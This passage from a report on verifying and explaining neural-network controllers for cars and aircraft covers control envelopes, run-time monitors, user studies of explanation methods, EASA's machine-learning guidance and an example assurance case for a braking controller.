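In the cart-pole task, the normal reward depends only on the pole's angle, and a run ends if the cart leaves its track. To find bad trajectories, the team let the run continue after that and added a penalty for speed. The table shows average rewards, where higher is better, and the highest penalties found over 2,000 steps, where a negative value is good.

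| Controller | Average reward, explicit (used in training) | Average reward, semi-implicit | Highest penalty, explicit | Highest penalty, semi-implicit | Highest penalty, semi-implicit, half the time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 383 | 381 | −227 | −307 | 396,075 |
| Small network, 25 neurons | 333 | 273 | 521 | 2,684,697 | 798,442 |
| Tuned formula | 334 | 220 | 29,878 | 41,447 | 11,204 |

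In one of the formula's bad runs, the pole stayed almost upright while the cart moved away faster and faster. The normal reward would have been nearly perfect until the cart left the track.

Cyranka and colleagues conclude that controllers with more parameters are more robust. In the cart-pole task, the deep network's average penalty was lower than the formula's (426 against 2,257 in the training simulator), which supports this conclusion, but the worst cases are less clear. When the time step was halved, the deep network's worst run was 35 times as bad as the formula's, and the small network had the worst run of all. The team also couldn't prove the deep network's penalties in this task, because the intervals became too wide over so many steps.

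The tasks are also very small, with states described by two and four numbers, and the paper compares only one deep network per task. The proofs concern the simulators, not a physical pendulum. The results show that controllers with similar average rewards can behave very differently in closed loop, but they are too limited to show that formulas are generally less safe than networks.

### Deploying the surrogate

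If the surrogate replaces the network as the controller, as Bastani and colleagues' repaired Pong tree does, engineers don't have to transfer the proof to the network. They still have to accept any loss of performance and verify the surrogate, because a good average reward did not guarantee that the pendulum formulas were safe.

Engineers can also derive a readable controller from the safety requirement instead of from a network. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) does this for a car on a single straight lane. The controller is a control envelope, which specifies all the accelerations that are safe in each state and leaves the choice among them open. If no acceleration under consideration is safe, a car that is following another brakes.

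Suppose both cars are travelling at 24 m/s. The car behind can always brake at 6 m/s² or more, so it needs at most 48 m to stop. The car in front might brake at 8 m/s² and stop in 36 m. If the car behind keeps its speed for up to 0.5 s before its next decision, it covers up to another 12 m. If each car is 5 m long, the distance between their front bumpers must exceed 48 + 12 − 36 + 5 = 29 m for keeping speed to be safe.

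Prebet and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car that stays within the envelope never collides with the other car, however long the trip. The proof holds for any parameter values within stated constraints, even if the reaction time and braking force vary during the trip. It doesn't cover bends or lane changes. A learned controller may still be needed to choose a comfortable and efficient acceleration from those allowed.

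### Proving a limit on the difference

If the network stays in control, engineers can try to prove a value for ε. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang and Shao (2023) do this for a large network and a smaller copy. They combine the two into one network that outputs the difference between them, then use a verification tool to find the largest possible difference over a whole range of inputs. The smaller copy is not readable, but the same method would work for a readable surrogate that the tool can handle.

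In a cruise-control example, a network with two layers of five neurons each replaced one with five layers of 20 neurons each. The two networks' acceleration commands differed by at most 1.02 m/s². Calculating every position the car could reach during three seconds of driving took 1.1 seconds with the small network and 12.4 seconds with the large one.

This makes the result less precise. If the commands differed by 1.02 m/s² for the full three seconds, the car could end up about 4.6 m from its predicted position, ignoring any delay in its response. The calculation also wrongly widens the small network's range of commands by only half the maximum difference in each direction, although the large network's command can differ by the full amount. Engineers would have to repeat the calculation with the full amount before relying on the result.

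Another approach starts with a controller that has a safety proof and trains a network to approximate it. Recent examples use model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly uses a model of the system to calculate the best sequence of actions and carries out only the first. This can be too slow for a small on-board computer, so engineers may want to replace it with a network. They design the original controller to remain safe despite any error of up to ε in its commands. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) presents a training method designed to keep the network's error within that limit, so that the safety guarantee also holds for the network without a separate check after training.

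*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) explains how samples can contribute to such a proof. The training data must cover the whole set of states closely enough, and engineers must know how fast each controller's output can change between samples. Suppose they compare the two controllers at 500 evenly spaced gaps between 0 and 100 m, so every gap is within 0.1 m of a tested one, and the largest difference they measure is 0.05 m/s². If the two commands can change by at most 2 and 1 m/s² per metre, the difference can grow by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3 m/s² between samples, so ε is 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35 m/s².

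Sampling becomes impractical with many inputs. Covering five inputs with 500 values each would take about 31 trillion samples. A larger ε requires fewer samples, but the original controller must then leave wider safety margins.

With a control envelope, the network does not have to match any particular action. Prebet and colleagues searched for states in which a network chooses an acceleration outside the envelope. For their first network, the search took 3.6 hours and led to 538 crashes in the default simulation. For a revised network, it took 1.9 hours and led to 4,852. These counts are not crash rates, because the search targeted failures, but they show that the safety proof does not hold for either network.

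The team also found that the simulator did not match its written specification. By default, the "brake" command only lowered the target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. A proof that assumes "brake" slows the car does not apply to such a system, so the team had to train new networks with direct control of the brakes.

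### Enforcing the limit while driving

A run-time monitor can enforce the bound ε without any proof about the network. At every step, it compares the network's action with the verified surrogate's and uses the surrogate's if they differ by more than ε, so the vehicle's action is always within ε of the surrogate's. The earlier formula then bounds how far the vehicle's path can stray, with L now measured for the surrogate's closed loop.

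The drawback is frequent interventions against harmless actions, which would be likely with the rules extracted from Ford's motorway planner. A monitor based on a control envelope intervenes only if the proposed action is outside the envelope. Prebet and colleagues also describe a less disruptive version, called a shield, which selects the network's most probable safe action. If the network gives "accelerate" a probability of 0.6, "keep speed" 0.3 and "brake" 0.1, and accelerating is unsafe, the shield selects "keep speed", whereas a simple fallback would brake.

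*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) applies run-time checking to barrier certificates, functions that separate safe from unsafe states. Proving a certificate for every state in advance can be difficult, so a monitor checks it only for the states the vehicle could reach next. The monitor needs no access to the controller, and it activates a fail-safe before the vehicle leaves the certified region. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, it detected violations and kept the satellite safe with little extra computation. However, checking during operation can't show beforehand that the satellite will complete its mission without the fail-safe.

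*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the Simplex architecture, with its monitor and verified backup, for controllers built around large general-purpose AI models.

Any such handover has to happen early enough to allow for the distance the car travels between the monitor's checks. At 12 m/s and ten checks a second, that distance is 1.2 m, so the monitor has to intervene at 19.2 m instead of 18 m.

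## Do explanations help the people who have to judge the system?

Proofs and run-time monitors still depend on people. Someone has to decide whether the proved property is the right one and whether the evidence justifies releasing the vehicle. Researchers who test whether explanations help with such judgements often merge four outcomes:

- Feeling of understanding: people report that the explanation makes sense to them.
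- Trust: people say, or show by their behaviour, that they would rely on the system.
- Prediction: people correctly state what the system will do next.
- Fault detection: people notice that the system is wrong, or work out when it will be.

Only prediction and fault detection bear directly on safety. A driver who reads "this car brakes for stopped vehicles" may understand the sentence, trust the hazard-light network more and then fail to intervene when the car approaches an unlit lorry.

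A high prediction score can also be misleading. Suppose a car acts correctly in 95 of 100 scenes. An observer who knows nothing about its network and always predicts correct driving will score 95% but miss all five faults. A useful study therefore includes scenes where the car does something unexpected, and compares people with and without explanations.

*ReShap* (2026) measures some of these outcomes separately, recording accuracy, response time and a trust rating. Its 50 participants look at scenes from the game Ms. Pac-Man alongside a decision tree and work out which action the tree selects. The task tests whether people can follow the tree, but not whether they would notice a bad rule in it.

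### Approving rules that allow a robot to lose

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) came closer to an assessor's task in *STL*. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements that involve time. For example, G[0,10](d > 0) means that the gap d stays above zero throughout the first ten seconds, and F[0,10](v = 0) means that the speed v reaches zero at some point during those ten seconds.

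The 62 participants judged rules for a team of simulated robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red robots, which never moved. For each set of rules, participants chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that follows the rules wins.
- No plan can follow the rules.
- Some plans follow the rules but lose.

Each person judged 30 of 60 cases. The rules appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants first received instructions and practice questions with feedback, and they earned extra money for correct answers.

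On average they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so anyone who always answered "every plan wins" would have scored about 50%.

Participants were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but the reverse was true of rules that allowed the blue team to lose, where mistakes are more dangerous. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. The same shortcut would fail for a car. The rule F[0,10](v = 0) allows the car to stop short of an obstacle, but also to stop by hitting it, so a reader who thinks only of the first case will approve the rule.

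Changing the format made no significant difference to the accuracy of participants' judgements, although they tended to prefer the English text, which felt easiest.

Accuracy was weakly correlated (0.28) with familiarity with formal methods, the mathematical techniques used to specify and verify systems. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with these methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. An assessor's confidence may therefore be a poor sign that they have read the rules correctly.

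The results are a reason for caution about calling extracted rules readable. The specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols each, far fewer than a realistic controller would need. Reading a single action from a decision tree is easier than the task in this experiment, because the tree fixes one action for each state. But an assessor who has to approve the whole tree has a similar task, because they must determine whether anything the rules allow can end in a collision.

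Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

In a different kind of study, people predict a network's actions after seeing explanations of earlier ones. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports one such study with 124 students who had never taken an AI course. The students watched an agent trained with reinforcement learning play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map.

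The researchers randomly assigned sessions to saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Reward bars divide the agent's estimate of its future score into types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. The total for action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ꜀ Q꜀(s, a),

where c stands for the type of reward. Suppose attacking a weak fort has a value of +120 for harm to enemies and −50 for harm to friends, while attacking a strong fort has values of +60 and −10. The totals are 70 and 50, so the agent attacks the weak fort. The bars show that it does so despite expecting more harm to its friends.

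The students predicted each action before seeing what the agent did and the explanation for it, so an explanation could only improve their later predictions. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

Students who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. Predictions were a different matter:

| Decision | Result |
|---|---|
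| Four easy decisions | At least 75% of students without explanations predicted correctly |
| Three decisions where the explanations seemed to overload people | Students with both explanations did worst, and those with neither did best |
| Decisions that went against intuition, such as attacking elsewhere instead of protecting a friendly unit | All groups did no better than random guessing |

No group's predictions improved over the session. Students given both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Being able to describe an agent's general aims was evidently not enough to predict its next move.

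The agent also had a real fault. During training it sometimes acted at random and hit friendly units, and after the random actions stopped it still predicted large penalties for harming friendly units, even when it attacked enemies. Only eight students mentioned the problem, and all eight had seen reward bars. This is encouraging for reward bars, because a saliency map does not show what outcome the agent predicts. But most of the students who saw the bars did not report the fault. Some may have noticed it without writing it down, since Anderson and colleagues asked for a general description, not a list of faults.

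In an earlier experiment with a Pac-Man agent, saliency maps that highlighted whole objects helped people predict the agent's actions no more than plain screenshots did. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), which reports the experiment, notes that the agent's choices often match what a person would do. It suggests testing saliency maps on cases people can't already predict from the screen.

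### Prototypes and well-placed trust

Kenny and colleagues measured trust calibration and task performance in a user study of PW-Net, the controller that compares each situation with examples chosen by people. Trust is well calibrated if people rely on a system more where it is reliable and less where it is not. If a car handles 99% of dry bends and 80% of icy ones, a well-calibrated driver pays closer attention on ice. PW-Net led to better calibration and task performance than either standard explanation methods or the unexplained black box.

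Calibrated trust is a much better goal than high trust, because it penalises reliance on a system that is about to fail. However, the result doesn't show that prototypes reveal hidden faults, such as a model matching scenes by their flashing lights.

### The traffic cone and the cyclist

The most realistic evidence comes from CW-Net, the planner that displays concepts as it drives. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test in which Motional's car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The planner was actually reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist, as its display indicated.

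In the cyclist test described earlier, the display's low value for "close to cyclist" made the safety driver more cautious. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the engineers had not configured the experimental planner to use information about cyclists. An engineer could have found this fault by checking the planner's list of inputs, but the driver had no such list, so the display was still useful to the driver.

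The team also ran online studies, because individual cases can't show how often a display helps. One involved nine Motional experts and 30 other people. Another, with 99 participants, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The Rundown reports that explanations improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour, including during surprising events. MIT News calls the improvement in the online studies significant but gives no figure.

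These studies tested prediction, so it is unknown whether CW-Net would reduce crashes. The larger one used recordings of a car driven manually on public roads, and participants did not have to take over a moving vehicle. According to The Rundown, the developers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner, and acknowledge that drivers needed time to interpret the displayed probabilities. The concept classifier also makes mistakes. If it displays "close to cyclist" when the planner has reacted to a signpost, a driver may wrongly assume that the planner will handle the next cyclist.

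### Four seconds to read and decide

A driver has little time to read an explanation. In a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, described in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would hit a collision scene ahead. At the speed limit of 100 km/h, a car covers about 194 m in that time.

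Under the earlier braking rule, the car needs about 78 m to stop, including half a second of reaction time. The remaining 116 m leave the driver just over four seconds to look up from another activity, understand the scene, read any explanation and decide. The Delft experiment varied the traffic and the driver's other activity, but not the explanation, so it doesn't show whether an explanation would help or distract. A remote operator would have less time, because any delay in the video link uses up part of those four seconds.

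The takeover request also depends on the car detecting the danger. Near the cyclist, the planner would have continued on its unsafe path without requesting a takeover. The explanation helped there because the driver learned from one stop to be careful at the next. A display may therefore help more during training and supervised testing, when people have time to think about it, than in the last seconds before a collision.

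### What developers can do that participants can't

Developers can fairly object that laboratory studies don't reflect how developers use explanations. Anderson and colleagues gave each student a 20-minute tutorial and then at most eight minutes for most decisions. A developer can study one failure for days, change the network, search the recordings for similar scenes and run the simulator again. The researchers at Motional could test both explanations of the unexpected stop by removing the cone and seeing what happened.

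Participants in the study by Siu and colleagues had to imagine every plan that the rules allowed. An engineer could instead use a solver to search for a losing plan, as Bastani and colleagues did when they found the fault in their Pong tree. The engineer would then need to understand only one counterexample.

Experience probably matters too. Siu and colleagues cite earlier research in which years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than type of training did. They acknowledge that their own participants were new to the task, and they do not apply their results directly to professionals who check real robots.

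This objection is strong when applied to engineers who look for faults and can test each suspicion. Several of the inspection methods described earlier revealed real faults, such as a planner that ignored its rear camera. However, published successes are a poor basis for estimating how well explanations work in general, because they rarely include the days a team lost to a misleading explanation and can't include the faults that nobody found.

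The objection is weaker for assessors. They often see a system for the first time, have less access to it than its developers, and must decide whether to approve it rather than how to improve it. The tendency to approve invalid rules is particularly worrying in this job. Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-analysed data from students and researchers who already knew a related logic. These participants did better overall but had more trouble recognising when something broke the rules.

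### A test with planted faults

A study could give real assessors 12 controllers each, six sound and six with faults planted by a separate team. One faulty controller might brake only for hazard lights, another might brake too late above 20 m/s, and a third might ignore cyclists. All the assessors would have several days to work with the usual test reports, a simulator and verification tools. Half would also receive explanations.

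The study would have to count wrongly rejected controllers as well as detected faults. Suppose the average assessor in each group gave these verdicts:

| Group | Faulty controllers rejected | Sound controllers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| With explanations | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Assessors who had the explanations found two more faults but also rejected three more sound controllers, so they became more suspicious but no better at telling good controllers from bad ones.

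For every verdict, the researchers should also record whether the assessor named the right cause, how confident they were, and whether they could predict the controller's actions in new scenes, especially those that trigger the fault. To measure overreliance, the researchers could give a third group convincing explanations taken from a different network. If this group approved more faulty controllers than the group without explanations, the assessors would be trusting explanations that they should have checked.

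Siu and colleagues' suggestions would be worth testing in the same way. They propose asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a single one is, and showing examples of the behaviour each specification allows. They also suggest that training people in auditing, where they practise looking for broken rules, may help more than training them to write rules.

Such a study would be expensive but feasible. If explanations raised the share of faults detected from 50% to 70%, a standard calculation shows that the study would need about 93 verdicts on faulty controllers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person judged six faulty controllers, each group would need at least 16 assessors, and more in practice because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other.

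The harder problem is that half of the controllers in this design are faulty, which would probably make assessors more suspicious than they are at work. If only one controller in ten were faulty, each assessor would have to examine 60 of them to encounter six faults, which would take 120 working days at two days per controller.

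## What aviation and road-vehicle rules ask for

The evidence an assessor may accept depends on the rules for the vehicle. Aviation has the most detailed official guidance on explaining neural networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper shows manufacturers what they will probably have to demonstrate. It is not law, but EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects until binding rules exist.

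The guidance divides AI systems into three levels by how much authority they have. A Level 1 system supports a person, who makes the decisions and carries out the actions. A Level 2 system can select and carry out actions itself, while a person oversees it and can override it. A Level 3 system has full authority. Issue 02 covers the first two levels and deals mainly with supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, as NVIDIA's steering network did. It leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue.

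### Four objectives for explanation

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, at the right time and level of detail. Operational explainability serves pilots and air traffic controllers. Development and post-operations explainability serves engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need far more detail about the system's inner workings. It begins with these objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval:

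- EXP-01: List everyone other than the end users who needs explanations, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise.
- EXP-02: Describe what each of them needs from an explanation to support development and learning assurance.
- EXP-03: Identify and document the methods that meet those needs.
- EXP-04: Design the system so that it can indicate how much confidence its output deserves, based on measurements or a calculation of uncertainty.

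For EXP-02, EASA expects explanations, at a minimum, to help strengthen the link between input and output, detect remaining bias, and show the absence of unintended behaviour. The last is the hardest, because no set of saliency maps could rule out further unintended behaviour.

EXP-03 distinguishes explanations of the model itself (global) from explanations of a single output (local). For image networks, EASA's example of a global explanation is a set of images that most strongly activate part of the network, and its example of a local one is a saliency map. These are only examples, and the objective does not require a test of faithfulness. An applicant could therefore document guided backpropagation, even though its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. But because EASA's definition requires the information to be reliable, an assessor would have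 good grounds to ask for that test.

EXP-04 calls for a measure of confidence rather than a reason. If a network reports 70% confidence that the road is clear, and such reports are right 70 times in 100, a driver or monitor knows to be careful but not what lowered the confidence.

Objectives EXP-05 to EXP-08 concern monitoring. The system must be able to check that its inputs stay within the operational design domain, that its outputs stay within their performance limits and that its confidence is high enough, and it must record the results. The input check covers both range and distribution. For a braking network trained on drives at up to 24 m/s, mostly above 10 m/s, a reading of 30 m/s is out of range, while an hour at 2 m/s is within range but distributed differently from the training data.

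EASA says recorded data should help operators manage safety, help manufacturers detect changes in behaviour and help investigators after an accident. Much of what EASA groups under explainability therefore does not require knowing why the network produced a particular action.

### Performance comes before explanation

Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process, so that the system meets its requirements and handles new data. EASA treats it as a prerequisite for explainability, which it considers "impractical" without confidence in the system's performance.

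Suppose a network brakes in time in only 80 of 100 test scenes. A faithful explanation of one successful stop may help an engineer improve the network, but it gives an assessor no reason to approve the network. The explanation becomes more useful once other evidence shows that the network performs well and the assessor needs to know whether it does so for the right reasons.

EASA also acknowledges that learning assurance may not make a complex network transparent enough, so its framework includes separate measures to reduce the risk that remains when nobody can fully open the "AI black box". The guidance therefore combines the positions described in this report. EASA asks for explanations, relies mainly on evidence about data and performance, and allows for networks that stay partly opaque.

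However, EASA limits what such a network may do. Aviation grades software and hardware by the consequences of failure, with A as the most critical level. EASA will initially accept supervised learning only in items below levels A and B, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. It cites a lack of operating experience and of agreed ways to meet some of the hardest objectives, so a better explanation would not by itself lift the limit.

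The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that black boxes are unsuitable for safety-critical systems if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Read literally, this would rule out most deep networks, including ones whose behaviour engineers had proved safe. The argument is stronger as a demand for access to a network's workings after a failure, because if a safety proof had rested on a false assumption, investigators could not learn from it what the network had responded to.

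### What EASA means by a surrogate

Issue 02 also contains two objectives for surrogate models, but they do not concern decision trees extracted from networks. EASA uses the term for models that approximate the output of a more detailed model, typically a physics simulation that takes too long to run. The objectives apply when the approximation is a learned one:

- SU-01: Record how accurate the reference model is, so that this can support the verification of the surrogate's accuracy.
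- SU-02: Identify, document and reduce the additional uncertainty that comes from using a surrogate.

In EASA's case, engineers use a network to approximate a model based on known physics, and the network may be harder to read than the model. This is almost the reverse of symbolic distillation. The ACAS Xu networks, which replaced a large table of collision-avoidance advice, are closer to EASA's case than to symbolic distillation.

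The reasoning behind SU-01 still applies, because a surrogate's errors can add to those of the model it approximates. If a simulation predicts stopping distances to within 1 m and its surrogate matches the simulation to within 0.5 m, the surrogate can be wrong by up to 1.5 m. Similarly, if a network brakes up to 2 m too late and a tree matches its braking point to within 1 m, the tree may brake up to 3 m too late, so closely matching a poor controller does not make the tree safe.

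EASA describes a learned surrogate as "another step away from reality" and warns that a reference model is hard to approximate when its behaviour jumps abruptly. A controller that switches from no braking to full braking has such a jump.

EASA also separates surrogates used only to improve a design from those that supply the final results. The equivalent distinction for trees is between those that suggest test scenes and those that control the vehicle. SU-01 does not carry over to a tree that engineers verify directly and put in control, because the original network's accuracy no longer matters.

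### From guidance to binding rules

EASA is turning this guidance into regulation under task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as the basis. EASA published the first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. Like Issue 02, it leaves reinforcement learning for later.

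EASA told Halldale that the proposed framework addresses explainability, initially limits how critical an AI system may be and bars certified systems from learning in operation. Developers would have to retrain them offline and put each update through a documented change process. The rover by Phan and colleagues would not qualify in that form because its network retrained whenever the backup took over.

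The draft is not yet law. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

The guidance has moved ahead of the rules. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, some of which would operate with no person present. EASA mentions no change to the explainability objectives in its announcement. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a blogger's summary of the opening chapters, reports that the issue still separates operational from development explainability.

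*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) also describes a proposal to lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The proposal excludes the most catastrophic types of failure. If EASA adopts it, manufacturers could gain more from measuring a safety benefit than from making a network easier to interpret.

It is less clear how the guidance on symbolic AI would treat a tree distilled from a network. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* describes symbolic AI as drawing inferences from a base of logic or knowledge, as an expert system does. A distilled tree only compares numbers with thresholds, like an ordinary program, but an algorithm derived those thresholds from a network's decisions. An assessor could read the tree as code but would still need to know which states the algorithm sampled.

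Manufacturers will also need agreed methods for showing that they meet the objectives. EASA expects some of these to come from industry standards, including ED-324/ARP6983. A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, WG-114/G-34, was still writing that standard when Issue 02 appeared, and Waller listed the group among EASA's partners in November 2025. The US Federal Aviation Administration is instead learning from individual applications first.

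Issue 02 applies its objectives to several systems, including Daedalean's camera-based landing guidance and Boeing's automatic taxiing. EASA presents these as demonstrations of the guidance, not as approvals, so they do not show how much an explanation would count in a certification decision. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve more independent systems, those at Level 2 or Level 3A, before 2035. Level 3A systems act on their own authority while a person safeguards them.

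Developers are also building explanation into products for today's cockpits. FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in an EASA competition, helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, according to AVweb. Its developer says that the crew can trace the software's reasoning and that the pilot makes the decision. Operational explainability is part of such a product's intended function, because a pilot who cannot follow a recommendation has little basis for accepting or rejecting it.

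### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft and cars

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets out requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisations using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. Neither article requires a particular explanation method or a network whose every step people can read.

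For aircraft, these duties apply through aviation law. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Chapter III, Section 2. For cars, the Act similarly amends the laws on vehicle approval, so future rules under those laws must take its requirements into account. A carmaker therefore has to look to vehicle regulations for the detailed duties.

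In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough for human oversight and suggests asking whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. A rule that relied on the driver in the Delft takeover scenario to read an explanation in about four seconds would include human oversight but probably not make it effective.

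### What a carmaker may have to explain

In road-vehicle regulation, "explain" can refer to the manufacturer's safety argument rather than the network's decisions. Under the UN rules on automated driving, a system should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal dated 31 May, recommends that the guidance accompanying these rules state that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply this level of safety. The proposal allows for national differences and more than one approach.

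One approach is to compare the system with a reference driver. At 12 m/s, a driver who takes 1 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² travels 12 m while reacting and 12 m while braking. The driver therefore needs 24 m to stop, while the vehicle in the running example needs 18 m. Another approach is to compare behaviour, such as whether the system slows down before a blind crossing as a careful driver would.

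The hazard-light network could do well in either comparison if every test obstacle had its lights flashing. The manufacturer could describe its benchmark fully and honestly without anyone discovering what the network responds to. Explanations of the network could help testers choose better obstacles, but the proposed wording does not require them.

Two industry standards give developers more scope to use such evidence. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires an assurance case. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, which ISO 26262 was not written to address, and also calls for an assurance argument. Under both, developers must support their claims, and that support can include an explanation of the network. Neither standard has a general requirement that the network be interpretable.

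### An assurance case for the braking controller

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a step-by-step method for building assurance arguments, adapted from an earlier method for supervised learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without a collision. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an assurance case whose goal is explainability. The agent comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership that includes the Alan Turing Institute and the British air traffic service NATS. Showing that people can understand such an agent would not show that it keeps aircraft apart, so safety needs separate evidence.

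For the braking controller, the main claim might be that on dry roads, at up to 24 m/s, the vehicle stops before it hits a stationary obstacle in its lane. Suppose a camera network estimates the gap to the obstacle and can overestimate it by up to 10%. A sensor measures the speed, and a separate component decides ten times a second whether to brake.

The basic stopping distance, 0.5v + v²/12, then needs two additions. The vehicle travels up to 0.1v metres between decisions, and the threshold must allow for the error in the estimate. The component must therefore brake whenever the estimated gap is at most

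1.1 × (0.6v + v²/12).

At 12 m/s, this is 1.1 × 19.2, or about 21.1 m. The team can divide the main claim into four smaller ones:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The network detects stationary obstacles, lit or unlit | Saliency study, followed by tests with edited images | Detection of other obstacles and in other conditions |
| The estimated gap is never more than 10% too large | Concept layer that outputs the gap, checked against measured distances | Accuracy where nobody measured |
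| The vehicle brakes whenever the estimate reaches the threshold | Verified tree that makes the decision | Whether the estimate is right |
| The brakes provide at least 6 m/s² within 0.5 s | Brake tests | Performance with worn brakes or on untested surfaces |

The saliency study might show that the network relies on hazard lights. The team might then retrain it, remove the lights from 300 new test scenes and find that the network detects the obstacle in every one. By the calculation used earlier for failure-free hours, the team could be 95% confident that the failure rate in such scenes is below 1%. The saliency maps show the team what to test, but the figure comes from the tests. Even a 1% failure rate would be far too high for a car that meets obstacles every day.

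The concept layer lets the team measure errors in the estimated gap directly, instead of inferring them from whether the vehicle braked, but it does not make the estimate accurate. Leakage matters less here than in the earlier lorry example, provided the decision uses only the measured speed and the displayed gap. If the estimate always stays within its 10% limit and the tree brakes correctly for every possible estimate, information hidden in the gap value cannot make the vehicle brake late.

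The surrogate provides the strongest evidence, but for the narrowest claim. The team distils a tree from a learned decision network, and a solver searches for any speed up to 24 m/s at which the tree fails to brake at or below the threshold distance. Because the tree compares one quantity at a time, it can only approximate the curved threshold in steps. It might brake at 21.2 m for all speeds from 11 to 12 m/s, although 18.4 m would be enough at 11 m/s. The vehicle sometimes brakes nearly 3 m earlier than necessary, which is safe but may annoy passengers and following drivers.

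If the original decision network stays in control, the team would also need a proven limit on how far its outputs can differ from the tree's, or a run-time monitor that enforces such a limit.

An assessor should also ask about the tools. For AI-based tools, EASA suggests that qualification, a formal check that a tool is fit for its purpose, may be unnecessary if someone independently verifies everything the tool produces. If people rely on the output without that verification, the tool should be qualified in proportion to the risk. The same principle makes sense for the other software in this case. A saliency program that only suggests test scenes can be wrong without invalidating the tests, but an error in the solver could lead people to accept a dangerous tree.
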